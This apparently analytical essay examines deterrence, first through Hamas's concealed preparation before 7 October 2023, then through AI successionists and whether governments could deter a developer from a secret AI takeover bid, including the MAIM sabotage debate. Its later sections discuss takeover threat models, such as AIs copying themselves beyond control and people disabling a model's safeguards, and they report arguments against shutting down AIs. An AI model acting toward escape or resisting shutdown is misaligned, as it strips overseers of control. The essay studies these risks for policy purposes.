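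A group may also attack mainly to influence its own public. When several movements compete for the same supporters, each may use violence to show that it is more committed than its rivals, and surviving the enemy's retaliation helps show this. Kirchofer reports that Hamas had gained popularity after fighting Israel, but lost popularity in Gaza in 2010, when other groups fired rockets and it did not.

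Before a state makes a threat, an analyst should ask who would benefit if the state carried it out. If the group's recruiters would benefit, the state needs a different threat or should concentrate on making attacks fail.

### Why a quiet year is weak evidence

If no attack follows the state's threat, the threat may have worked, or the group may be holding back while it builds strength for a larger attack (temporary deterrence). A year without attacks is likely in either case, so it does little to show which is true.

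A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a quiet year reveals about whether a group has been deterred. An analyst starts by thinking that a group is equally likely to be deterred or waiting. A deterred group has a 90 percent chance of staying quiet for a year, since some members might attack without permission. A waiting group has a 60 percent chance, since it might finish its preparations and attack. Out of 200 groups, half of each kind, about 90 deterred groups and 60 waiting groups would stay quiet. A quiet year therefore raises the analyst's estimate that the group is deterred from 50 percent to only 60 percent.

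| What the analyst has seen | Deterred groups that fit | Waiting groups that fit | Chance that the group is deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| A quiet year | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| A quiet year and signs of arming | 27 | 54 | 33% |

After a quiet year, 150 groups remain, of which 90 are deterred, so the analyst's belief in deterrence rises only from 50 to 60 percent. The analyst then finds signs that the group is arming. Such signs appear in 30 percent of deterred groups and 90 percent of waiting ones. Of the 81 groups that still fit, 27 are deterred, so belief falls to 33 percent, lower than it was before the quiet year.

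Five quiet years may be little more evidence of deterrence than one, because a group following a five-year plan would stay quiet for all five. If each year were an independent test, five quiet years would raise confidence in deterrence from 50 to 88 percent.

A group waiting to attack by surprise may be quieter than a deterred one, because a skirmish could ruin its plan. If such a group has a 95 percent chance of a quiet year, then seeing a quiet year should lower our belief that the group is deterred from 50 to 49 percent.

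Signs of arming can mislead too. Many groups arm to deter the state, and if 80 percent of deterred groups do so, seeing a group arm lowers the analyst's belief that it is deterred only from 60 to 57 percent. The analyst has to look for preparations that a deterred group would have little use for. The calculation also has to include other reasons a group might not attack, such as being too weak or never having wanted to.

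### Israel and Hamas before October 2023

Kirchofer judged in 2017 that Israel had achieved "considerable, though certainly not complete, successes" in deterring Fatah and Hamas. The theory was that repeated rounds of punishment would gradually teach an enemy to expect retaliation and lose hope of winning. After the 2014 war, the Gaza border was quieter than it had been since before Hamas took over, and the occasional rockets came from other groups. Hamas was as isolated as it had been in 2014 and about as capable of violence, so Kirchofer thought deterrence was the most likely reason for the calm.

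Kirchofer's judgement that Hamas was deterred was reasonable on that evidence, and he limited it to "at least for the time being". He noted that Hamas had quickly rebuilt its stock of rockets and still wanted to destroy Israel. But his reasons for believing in deterrence were almost as consistent with Hamas patiently preparing to attack. According to JNS, the Israeli military later concluded that Hamas had been developing plans to break through the Gaza border defences since 2016. Hamas may still have been deterred in 2017, since it could have had a plan ready without having decided to carry it out.

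Israel and Hamas fought for eleven days in May 2021 and drew opposite lessons. Israel believed that Hamas had suffered heavy losses and would avoid another major war. Captured documents described by Israel Hayom (2025) indicate that Hamas came to think it could destroy Israel in the near future. Hamas leaders said similar things in public, but Israel probably dismissed them as empty boasts.

Hamas then avoided major clashes for more than two years. Bergman, Rasgon and Kingsley's *Secret documents show Hamas tried to persuade Iran to join Oct. 7* describes the minutes of ten secret meetings of its leaders, which Israeli soldiers found on a computer in Gaza. In January 2022 the leaders discussed staying out of small fights so that they could concentrate on "the big project". By June they were about a month from being ready, but in the autumn they put off the attack while they sought help from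 Iran and Hezbollah. According to another passage in the minutes, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Secret Documents Show Hamas Tried to Persuade Iran*, they "must keep the enemy convinced that Hamas in Gaza wants calm".

The Jerusalem Post describes a September 2022 plan for doing this. Hamas would keep building border positions at a normal pace, advance talks on exchanging prisoners, and hold more drills near the fence. It would also call up its assault troops repeatedly, so that Israel could not tell which call-up preceded an attack. This made a call-up almost as likely on an ordinary day as before an attack, so it had little value as a warning. Hamas also stayed out of Israel's fighting with Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including in August 2022 and May 2023, although this made it look weak in Gaza.

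On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies broke through the border, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israel's response destroyed much of Gaza and killed tens of thousands of Palestinians.

### What Israel misread

The Israeli military published a summary of its own inquiry in February 2025. NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) reports that officers had wrongly assumed that Hamas was neither interested in a large war nor preparing for one. They thought it cared more about governing Gaza. Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) adds that the officers expected better living conditions in Gaza to weaken Hamas's motive for war.

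Israel had therefore given thousands of Gazans permits to work outside the territory, at up to ten times the local pay. This should have given Hamas more to lose, as Kirchofer recommended. An Israeli security source told The Irish Times (2023), "They caused us to think they wanted money." The permits meant that a war would put Gazans' incomes and Hamas's popularity at risk, but Hamas's leaders evidently cared more about the war they were planning.

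Hamas's leaders also saw risks in waiting. To Vima carried a Wall Street Journal report on minutes from days before the attack, in which Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, said that talks between Israel and Saudi Arabia could marginalise the Palestinian cause. He thought only an "extraordinary act" would stop the talks. Hamas also wanted to act before Israel deployed a new laser that could shoot down rockets. Its leaders may have believed Israel would retaliate and still expected their cause to do worse if they held back. A more forceful threat probably would not have prevented the attack, though better intelligence might have exposed it.

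Trager and Zagorcheva had expected temporary deterrence to be short because enemies would discover the preparations. Israel did find evidence of Hamas's preparations but dismissed it. In 2022 its military intelligence obtained Hamas's attack plan, which it code-named Jericho Wall, and judged it unrealistic. In July 2023 an analyst in its signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas exercise closely followed the plan, and a superior called the scenario imaginary.

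Ynetnews reports that nobody had systematically challenged the official view of Hamas, and that confidence in the border barrier led Israel to station fewer troops there. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph compares the 2023 failure with the surprise attack on Israel in 1973, when many intelligence officers gave warning but their chief ignored them. In 2023, he says, most of the intelligence directorate was wrong (quoted in Milshtein, 2026, *50 years and one day*). In November 2026, Herzi Halevi, who commanded the military during the 2023 attack, called it "a failure that could have been prevented" (Eichner, 2026, *Former IDF chief*).

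The story is still incomplete. Helm (2026) reported in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry on the third anniversary of the attack. Most of the Hamas documents have come from the Israeli military, whose officers might prefer to blame a clever deception rather than their own mistakes. Hamas officials who later boasted about the deception also had a motive to present every earlier retreat as cunning. The minutes are better evidence than the boasts because the leaders did not write them for the public, and reporters checked parts of the minutes with people close to Hamas.

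### Telling restraint from preparation

To tell whether a threat is working, an analyst should look for behaviour that would be common in a deterred group and rare in one that is waiting, or the reverse. The table is inferred mainly from the Hamas case and the calculation above.

| What to examine | Suggests restraint | Suggests preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Practice in defending territory | Rehearsals of the forbidden act, such as crossing a border and taking hostages |
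| Private discussions | What retaliation would do to the cause | Dates, surprise and readiness |
| Contacts with allies | Requests for help in keeping the peace | Requests to join an attack |
| Concessions | Steps that are hard to reverse, such as disbanding assault units or admitting inspectors | Promises and pauses that the group can reverse in a day |
| Response to the threat | More caution when the threat grows, less when it weakens | A timetable that hardly changes with the threat |
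| View of the future | The cause can afford to wait | Time is running out |

Hamas kept the border calm, asked for economic help, arrested people who fired rockets and stayed out of other groups' wars. These actions reassured Israel, but they are not in the table because a group waiting to attack would do them too. None of the signs in the table is decisive either. For example, a deterred group may rehearse an invasion to make its own threats believable, so the analyst should look for several signs from different sources.

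The state also has to decide what to do while it is unsure whether a group is deterred or only waiting. Even if the analyst is 60 percent confident that the group is deterred, a 40 percent chance that it is waiting is far too high to justify reducing the border guard. Someone outside the team that designed the threat should argue for preparation, since the designers have a reason to see calm as success.

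Acting on a warning can make it look mistaken. According to some reports, Hamas planned to attack on the eve of Passover in April 2023 but called it off after noticing that Israeli forces had changed their positions. When no attack came, the Israeli military treated the warning as a false alarm. If the reports are right, a fairly small alert delayed the attack by six months but also led Israel to take the next warning less seriously.

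## What developers who want AI to replace humanity value

Israel misjudged Hamas partly because its officers thought the group would rather govern Gaza than fight a large war. An analyst could similarly misjudge AI successionists by assuming they all want the same thing. Some care a great deal about what kind of AI takes over. Others mainly want fast progress, or think a takeover is inevitable.

Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) gives the most detailed account of successionists, who want AI to succeed humanity. According to Samuel, they regard AI as humanity's "rightful heir". They think AI could become morally better than people, so they consider it wrong to hold AI back, or even to align it with human values.

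### The advocates in their own words

"Worthy successor" is Daniel Faggella's phrase for a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. Faggella is an entrepreneur who researches the AI market. In *Joscha Bach*, a podcast episode named after its guest, he says the series explores which posthuman minds "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He mainly wants a successor to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience.

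Richard Sutton, the most eminent scientist in the group, shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In an October 2025 essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compared AIs to children and asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When asked if he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA".

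The physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism (e/acc) in 2022. He calls it a "meta-religion" based on faith that the universe tends towards increasingly intelligent systems, and he thinks people should help this along by developing AI as fast as they can. Verdon has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that he values intelligence whether it runs on cells or chips.

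The view attributed to Google co-founder Larry Page comes from other people's memories. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that Page argued at a 2015 party for Elon Musk that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Page also reportedly accused Musk of "speciesism", or prejudice in favour of one's own species. Musk began competing with Google in AI soon afterwards, and an argument at a party is weak evidence of what Page thinks now.

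### The 2025 symposia

Faggella held a "Worthy Successor" symposium at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco in June 2025. He told Wired that people at the big laboratories know AI is likely to end humanity but have incentives not to discuss it. According to Futurism's *Perchance to Dream*, he wrote on LinkedIn that the guests included founders of AI companies valued at $100 million to $5 billion, and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). He was praising his own event, so his description of the guests is not reliable.

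A second symposium followed that September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Samuel saw people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, three of the leading AI developers, and from think tanks that influence American AI policy. The organisers let her attend on condition that she name only the keynote speakers.

Not everyone who attended agreed. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, came to argue that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree. Those who disagreed with Carson wanted different things. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist hoped people would merge with AI, though he expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said humans need not survive, because AIs learn from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

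### Four positions that are easy to confuse

Faggella thinks replacement is good only if the successor meets certain standards. In New York he described consciousness as a flame that humanity carries, and asked whether AI might carry it further. If an AI with no experiences killed everyone, the flame would go out. Someone with this view can want AI to replace humanity eventually and still object to every AI that exists today.

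A second position is that more intelligence is good in itself. Verdon comes closest to this view, because he puts his faith in the process that produces intelligence and sets no moral test for the result. Page's reported view is similar, although he may only have expected advanced AI to turn out well.

Samuel lists several powerful people who have shown sympathy for e/acc. The investor Marc Andreessen named its thinkers among his "patron saints", Garry Tan of the start-up investor Y Combinator put "e/acc" in his social media profile, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joked that Verdon could not "outaccelerate" him. This doesn't make Andreessen or Altman a successionist, because e/acc also attracts people who just want faster technology and fewer rules. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto presents technology as a benefit to people. Altman was among the executives who warned in November 2026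 against handing society over to AI or losing control of it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

The third position is that replacement is inevitable. The writer Ginevra Davis, who spoke at the San Francisco symposium, defends it in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. She takes her central image from Musk, who wrote in 2014 that he hoped humanity was not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and stops once the main system is running. Davis argues that a superintelligence will, by definition, act in ways that people cannot imagine, let alone prepare for, so even a perfect plan would probably not make it safe for them.

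If that is right, people could not control a superintelligence once it existed, but it does not follow that anyone has to build one. Sutton tried to show that someone will in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no authority can make all of humanity act together, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. His argument depends heavily on the first step, and a few governments that controlled the supply of advanced chips might be able to stop or delay the later ones without uniting humanity.

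People can also believe an outcome is inevitable without wanting it. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that permanent rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome" but that nobody could now stop superintelligence (*Handing over humanity*, 2026). Musk seems to have moved from fear towards acceptance. In a post of October 2026, he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (reproduced in Torres, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, 2026). Many readers took this post as approval of replacing humanity, though he did not say in it what should happen to people.

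The last position is that human extinction is itself the aim. No prominent AI developer is known to hold it. The researcher at the New York drinks was willing to accept extinction, but he valued the AI that would come afterwards. Ginevra Davis treats the end of human dominance as the completion of humanity's task, which is closer to welcoming extinction, but she is an essayist, not an AI developer.

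The philosopher Émile Torres uses the word "pro-extinctionist" much more broadly. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) distinguishes people who want separate AIs to displace humanity from people who hope to become digital beings themselves. Torres argues that the second group's plan would also end in extinction, because the new beings would have little reason to keep ordinary humans around. Torres may be right about the outcome, but an analyst needs to know what people want, because someone who hopes to live for a million years as software has very different fears from someone who is content to be replaced.

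### What each of them would hate to lose

The middle column of this table is inferred from public statements. The last column gives views on regulation and safety that support or count against this inference.

| Position | What its holder would probably hate to lose | Stated views on regulation and safety |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement is good if the successor is worthy | The chance of a conscious successor | Faggella favours international coordination and would accept slower progress |
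| More intelligence is good in itself | The pace of progress and the freedom to build | Verdon opposes rules that would slow AI or concentrate control of it |
| Replacement is inevitable | A place in history; for scientists, freedom to research | Sutton opposes central control of AI, while Musk has supported some regulation |
| Extinction is the aim | The extinction itself | No known developer to check |

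Faggella's entry has the best support. He told Wired that his group was not advocating the destruction of humanity, and that if anything it wanted AI to slow down until people knew AI was going in the right direction. Someone who cared most about speed would be unlikely to say this. However, Faggella does not run an AI laboratory, so he would lose little from a slowdown. It would be stronger evidence if the head of a laboratory gave up a lead over competitors because the laboratory's AI might not be conscious.

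Verdon's opposition to regulation fits his philosophy and also his business, since his company aims to build very energy-efficient computers for AI. If he fights a slowdown, it is probably both for the sake of the universe and because it would hurt his company. One way to separate these motives would be to see how he responded to a rule that slowed AI but brought his company customers.

Sutton seems to value freedom at least as much as rapid AI development. He has compared calls for central control of AI to calls for central control of people, and prefers a world in which many independent agents cooperate. He would therefore probably object to a licensing system even if it hardly delayed AI. His comparison of AIs to children suggests he may also fear that people will mistreat or enslave AIs.

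It is harder to say what someone has to lose if they believe success is inevitable. The same problem arises with religious groups that take victory for granted. Such believers can still be uncertain about their own part in the outcome and whether anyone will remember them as having helped.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people who build a technology they believe may be catastrophic feel a painful tension, and look for a story in which they are heroes on the right side of history. This is a reason to think that AI developers care about how they are remembered. Successionism offers such a story, but so does the more common belief that it is better for "the good guys" to build AGI first, so a wish to be remembered well does not distinguish successionists from their colleagues. The explanation is also speculative, and a belief can be true even if people hold it because it flatters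 them.

The best evidence that successionists value public respect is their behaviour at the symposia. They know that most people find their view repugnant, and the organisers let a reporter in only on the condition that most guests remain anonymous. This suggests that many would rather keep their jobs and reputations than argue openly for their cause, though some may only have wanted to avoid harassment or keep their employers out of the news.

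There is little evidence about what any of these people would give up for an AI successor. Nothing public suggests that Faggella, Sutton, Verdon or Page would go to prison for one, as a fanatic might. Saying at a party that humanity's end would be acceptable "on the cosmic level" is much easier than giving up a salary for that belief. The journalist Jasmine Sun, interviewed by Qureshi (2026), found that people in the AI industry were variously driven by optimism about humanity, belief that technology determines history, fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass", and the wish to build a worthy successor.

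### Humanist objections and the replies to them

Samuel objects that value is always value to someone. Humans matter to humans, so it makes no sense to ask them to step aside because AI would be worth more from a cosmic point of view. Successionists call this speciesism, and Faggella thinks it absurd to tie morality forever to "23 chromosomes". They are right that an AI's suffering would matter if it could suffer, but that is a reason to treat AIs well, and people's interests would still count.

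James Hughes, who supports radical human enhancement, makes a related objection in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes, 2026). The bioethicist Nick Agar had argued against enhanced humans on the grounds that people's values are rooted in what they are, and that nothing obliges people to create beings who will replace or rule them. Hughes adopts this argument but thinks it works better against machine minds, which would be far more alien, and that people could still enhance themselves gradually and democratically.

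The historian of ideas Sarah Bakewell dislikes both the wish for humanity to disappear and the wish to expand it vastly. In *Sarah Bakewell on Posthumanism, Transhumanism*, she observes that people on both sides see humanity as "something transitional or wrong". A successionist could correctly answer that species have always been transitional, but the fact that something happens in evolution doesn't make it right.

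James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, argues that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it, and so let a small group of technologists decide everyone's future. Believers in inevitability can reply that asking for consent is pointless if someone will build AGI anyway. This reply is partly self-fulfilling, because engineers who believe it are less likely to refuse to help.

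David Shapiro, a writer and former successionist, still finds parts of the case for succession compelling. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro, 2026), he argues that unless people have souls or something like them, nothing in physics keeps humans superior to machines. But his argument only shows that a superior machine is possible, and successionists also need to show that it should take over.

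### How common the view is

Observers disagree about how many successionists there are. Samuel writes that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. Teslo says it does not seem common, Hughes calls its supporters a small group, and Shapiro says they are still few but growing in number. These accounts may be compatible, because a small group can have a lot of influence. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that few people held such beliefs but that those who did were in important positions.

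These are all personal impressions. Samuel was reporting from an event for people interested in the idea, where successionists would seem numerous. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks. Because the view is taboo, some successionists will conceal it, so any count will be too low. But newspapers are more likely to print a shocking remark from a party than a dull one, so the published quotations may exaggerate how often people say such things.

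*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites a larger estimate, from Teslo, that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports "handover". In a handover, people survive, probably in comfort, but AI decides the direction of their civilisation. Many supporters want this because they think it would protect humanity. Counting them as successionists would greatly overstate how many people accept human extinction.

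Even support for handover is disputed. According to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*, Axios reported in November 2026 that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand decisions over to superintelligent AI one day, and thought that in some circumstances it should. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Williams does not believe him, and argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's own writing. Outsiders cannot know what Amodei privately thinks, but nothing in the dispute shows that he supports succession, which is a different view from handover.

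### Beliefs and acts

People may lawfully believe that AI should replace humanity, write essays saying so and hold symposia about it. In the United States, the First Amendment protects this advocacy even when most people find it appalling. Developing advanced AI is also lawful, within the rules that apply to every developer.

Being a successionist is not evidence that someone is planning harm. Most successionists are talking about a distant future, and some, like Faggella, want more caution than the industry shows. Even if everyone who planned to release a dangerous AI were a successionist, it could still be true that hardly any successionists had such plans.

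A policy of deterrence would therefore have to name specific acts, such as stealing a powerful model and releasing it without safeguards, secretly disabling the controls on one, or training a system the law forbids. People with no interest in AI replacing humanity might also do these things for money, for a government or out of carelessness. The same rules would have to apply to them.

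## Whether a threat to their vision could deter these developers

Suppose a law forbids secretly building or releasing an AI system meant to displace humans. A developer who wants AI to take over may be willing to go to prison for it. A government could instead threaten that goal, by promising that a failed attempt would leave AI less likely to replace humanity than before. There is no public evidence that anyone plans such an attempt, and no government is known to have tried to deter one. Any judgment about whether the threat would work is therefore an inference from the experience of armed movements and from a debate about how states might restrain each other's AI projects.

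### What a government could threaten

| Threat | What it mainly does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the project | Prevents success | The developer may have hidden a copy |
| Ban advanced AI for a long time | Punishes, by making a later takeover less likely | It hurts people who did nothing, and other countries may carry on |
| Refuse to preserve the system | Punishes people who value that particular AI | They may hurry to release it |
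| Disgrace the idea of succession | Punishes, by costing the idea respect and support | Most successionists would be innocent |

A long general ban is punishment, but destroying the project is denial, because somebody else can still build a successor and the cause is roughly where it started.

Refusing to preserve the system would matter most to people attached to one particular AI. A trained model consists of weights, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. A government that seized the weights could store or delete them. Someone who thinks of AIs as children, as Richard Sutton does, might find deletion worse than prison. But that person would also have a strong reason to release the system before the police arrived.

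A failed attempt would probably disgrace the idea of succession without any help from the government, since most people already find the idea repugnant. Officials could add to the disgrace by campaigning against everyone who holds the view, but that would punish people like Daniel Faggella, who wants AI development to slow down.

### A test for one decisive bid

The earlier test suits a long campaign of attacks, but a takeover would be a single attempt, and success would be permanent. The following version of the test is an illustration with invented numbers.

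- The bid succeeds with chance *p*.
- Without the bid, the cause would eventually win with chance *q*.
- If the bid fails, the government punishes the cause with chance *c*.
- Punishment cuts the cause's chance of winning later from *q* to *r*.

Assume that the developer cares only about the cause, and that a failure nobody punishes leaves *q* unchanged.

A developer who holds back leaves the cause with chance *q*. A developer who makes the bid wins at once with chance *p*. If the bid fails, the cause still has chance *q* without punishment and *r* with it, which averages out at *q* − *c*(*q* − *r*). The threat deters the developer when the bid gives the cause a lower overall chance than holding back:

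*p* + (1 − *p*)[*q* − *c*(*q* − *r*)] < *q*

This simplifies to:

(1 − *p*)*c*(*q* − *r*) > *p*(1 − *q*)

The left side is the expected loss from punishment. The right side is the expected gain from the bid, which has a chance *p* of securing victory for a cause that might otherwise have lost.

Suppose the bid has a 20 percent chance of securing victory for the cause, which would otherwise have a 30 percent chance of prevailing. Punishment after a failed bid would cut that 30 percent to 5. Without punishment, the bid would raise the cause's chance by 14 percentage points on average. Certain punishment would remove 25 points in the 80 percent of cases where the bid fails, or 20 points on average. The threat therefore works only if the developer thinks punishment is more than 70 percent likely after a failure.

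| Situation | *p* | *q* | *r* | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | More than 70% |
| The bid is more likely to succeed | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | Even certain punishment fails |
| Better security halves the bid's chance | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | More than 31% |
| The cause will probably win anyway, but a ban would halve its chance | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | More than 12.5% |
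| The cause will probably win anyway, and a ban would barely matter | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.78 | Even certain punishment fails |

In the starting case, even certain punishment fails to deter a bid with more than about a 26 percent chance of success. The threat is therefore useful only against bids that would probably fail. Denial and punishment also help each other, since a government that makes the bid harder can deter it with a less certain punishment.

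### Nobody retaliates after a successful takeover

A government usually survives a bombing and can strike back, but it could not do so after a complete AI takeover. This is why, in the test, punishment follows only a failed attempt.

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, surveys what experts have said about superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best human minds in every domain. Those who expect it to cause human extinction generally think that nobody could regain control of it once it was running with the wrong goals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), similarly concludes that people could stop a hostile AI only before it became superintelligent.

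Threatening the AI itself may not help either. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that sanctions, legal liability and even force may have little effect on an AI that can copy itself and secure its own computing power. A government therefore has to deter the people who might release such a system before they release it.

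If machines needed months to gain control, governments would have more time to fight back by cutting power or destroying data centres. This would also be deterrence by denial, because it would lower the takeover's chance of success. But wrecking a country's electricity supply would do so much harm that a developer might doubt anyone would do it in time.

### How the test applies to different successionists

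People who think succession is inevitable put *q* and *r* close together, because they expect AI to win whatever governments do. In the last row of the table, the bid adds 4 points and a ban subtracts at most 1.6, so no threat to the cause can work. But these people also have little to gain. If the cause already has a 98 percent chance, a bid with a 20 percent chance of success adds less than half a point. An ordinary prison sentence might deter them if they care at all about their freedom, but the test assumes they don't.

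A threat to the general prospects of AI would matter little to a developer who wants to build the successor personally. This developer would see a rival's success as a defeat, and may have little chance of building it first. They might care more about being left out of the history books.

People who want a worthy successor should be easier to deter, because a takeover by the wrong AI would permanently ruin their cause. Suppose the bid still has a 20 percent chance of putting an AI in charge, but only half of those AIs would be worthy. The bid then has a 10 percent chance of achieving the cause, a 10 percent chance of ruining it, and an 80 percent chance of failing, as before. With *q* at 0.3 and *r* at 0.05, the chance of punishment needed to deter the developer falls from 70 percent to 20 percent. If the cause had a 60 percent chance without the bid, the developer would do better to hold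 back even without a threat.

Doubt about whether a system is conscious could therefore deter these developers. Someone who hopes to pass on the flame of consciousness, as Faggella puts it, should be reluctant to release a system that may not be conscious. A government could fund research on whether AIs are conscious and publish the results, including inconclusive ones. The risk is that the research convinces someone that a particular system is conscious and deserves to be free.

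People who think more intelligence is good in itself would accept almost any capable AI, and many of them want it soon. The test doesn't account for this impatience. Suppose an impatient developer values victory in the distant future only half as much as victory now. In the fourth row of the table, *q* then counts as 0.4 and *r* as 0.2, and the chance of punishment needed to deter the developer rises from 12.5 to 75 percent. A long ban frightens these people more than anyone else, but a slow lawful route to the same end also appeals to them less.

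If a developer's aim were human extinction, a ban on AI would close only one route to it. The government and the developer would want exactly opposite things, so neither would trust the other to keep a bargain. The government would have to rely on making the attempt fail.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterring dangerous AI projects is aimed at states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper argues that a country close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of the system or lost it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a country that expects sabotage has less reason to try.

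To sabotage a rival's AI project, a state could first spy on it, and agents or hackers might then quietly corrupt a training run. If that failed, the state could openly attack data centres with cyberweapons, then with missiles, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear to one another in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, because the arrangement depends on everyone's projects staying vulnerable.

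MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, which threatens retaliation after a nuclear attack, but MAIM stops a project before completion. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), classifies sabotage of the project as denial and attacks on other assets as punishment. It expresses doubt that the denial would be good enough. Stuxnet, the computer worm built to wreck Iranian centrifuges, probably damaged only about 11 percent of those it could have reached, and a developer whose training run is corrupted can return to an earlier saved version. In the small sample of war games the author had seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides' AI projects but never stopped them.

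Critics also doubt that a state could say what would provoke an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, so a country can approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify a war. They add that sabotage might bring retaliation. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, which could deter China from sabotaging an American project.

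Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that threats can work without a precise line. They say sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs were designing their own successors without human help, a process they expect to take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also observe that no rival has brought down the American power grid, although nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would lead to nuclear war. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because rivals may not have wanted to attack the grid. Their general point is still reasonable, since people often keep well away from a line when they do not know exactly where it is.

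Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise the most important objection here in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a country is essentially no worse off if its project is sabotaged than if it halts the project itself, because it loses the programme either way, so it may as well go ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is still useful against a determined rival, because protecting a project is expensive and slows it down, and because a rival that ignores repeated warnings reveals its intentions.

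Oscar Delaney later put numbers on the argument in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These are one person's guesses, but they show how a result that depends on several fairly likely steps can be unlikely.

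More recent writers have not settled the question. Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, but they think an attack would be much more likely if AI systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. Mazarr's RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Another RAND essay, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), proposes making the AI industry more resilient without disrupting American progress. Resilience might calm a frightened government, but it would do little to deter someone who wants AI to take over.

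### When the target is a developer

The RAND objection is much stronger when the developer is a fanatic than when it is a country. If the government only stops the project, *r* equals *q*, so the left side of the test is zero and any bid with some chance of success is worth making. A country would also weigh the huge investment it would lose and the risk of war, but the developer in the test cares about neither.

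Hendrycks and colleagues do not rely on MAIM against extremists. They say it requires that only rational actors have destabilising AI, and they want to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from "rogue actors" because these are "less predictable". But a successionist might be rational and predictable. The better reason for relying on security is that successionists may lose nothing they value when a bid fails.

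In other ways a developer is an easier target than a country. The developer's own government can send inspectors with a warrant, shut down a data centre and arrest people without starting a war. It can also reward employees who report a secret project. If only a few staff are involved, the company would probably help, since it would lose a valuable model and probably its business. But if the developer works abroad and a foreign government protects it, the problem is again one between states.

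Governments have barely prepared for this. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, finds that no American government office is responsible for extending deterrence to threats specific to AI. It lists theft of model weights, sabotage, supply chain attacks and coercion of AI staff as hostile acts that need a policy. These are mainly threats to an AI company from outsiders, although an insider could also steal a model.

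### Finding a secret project without making it hurry

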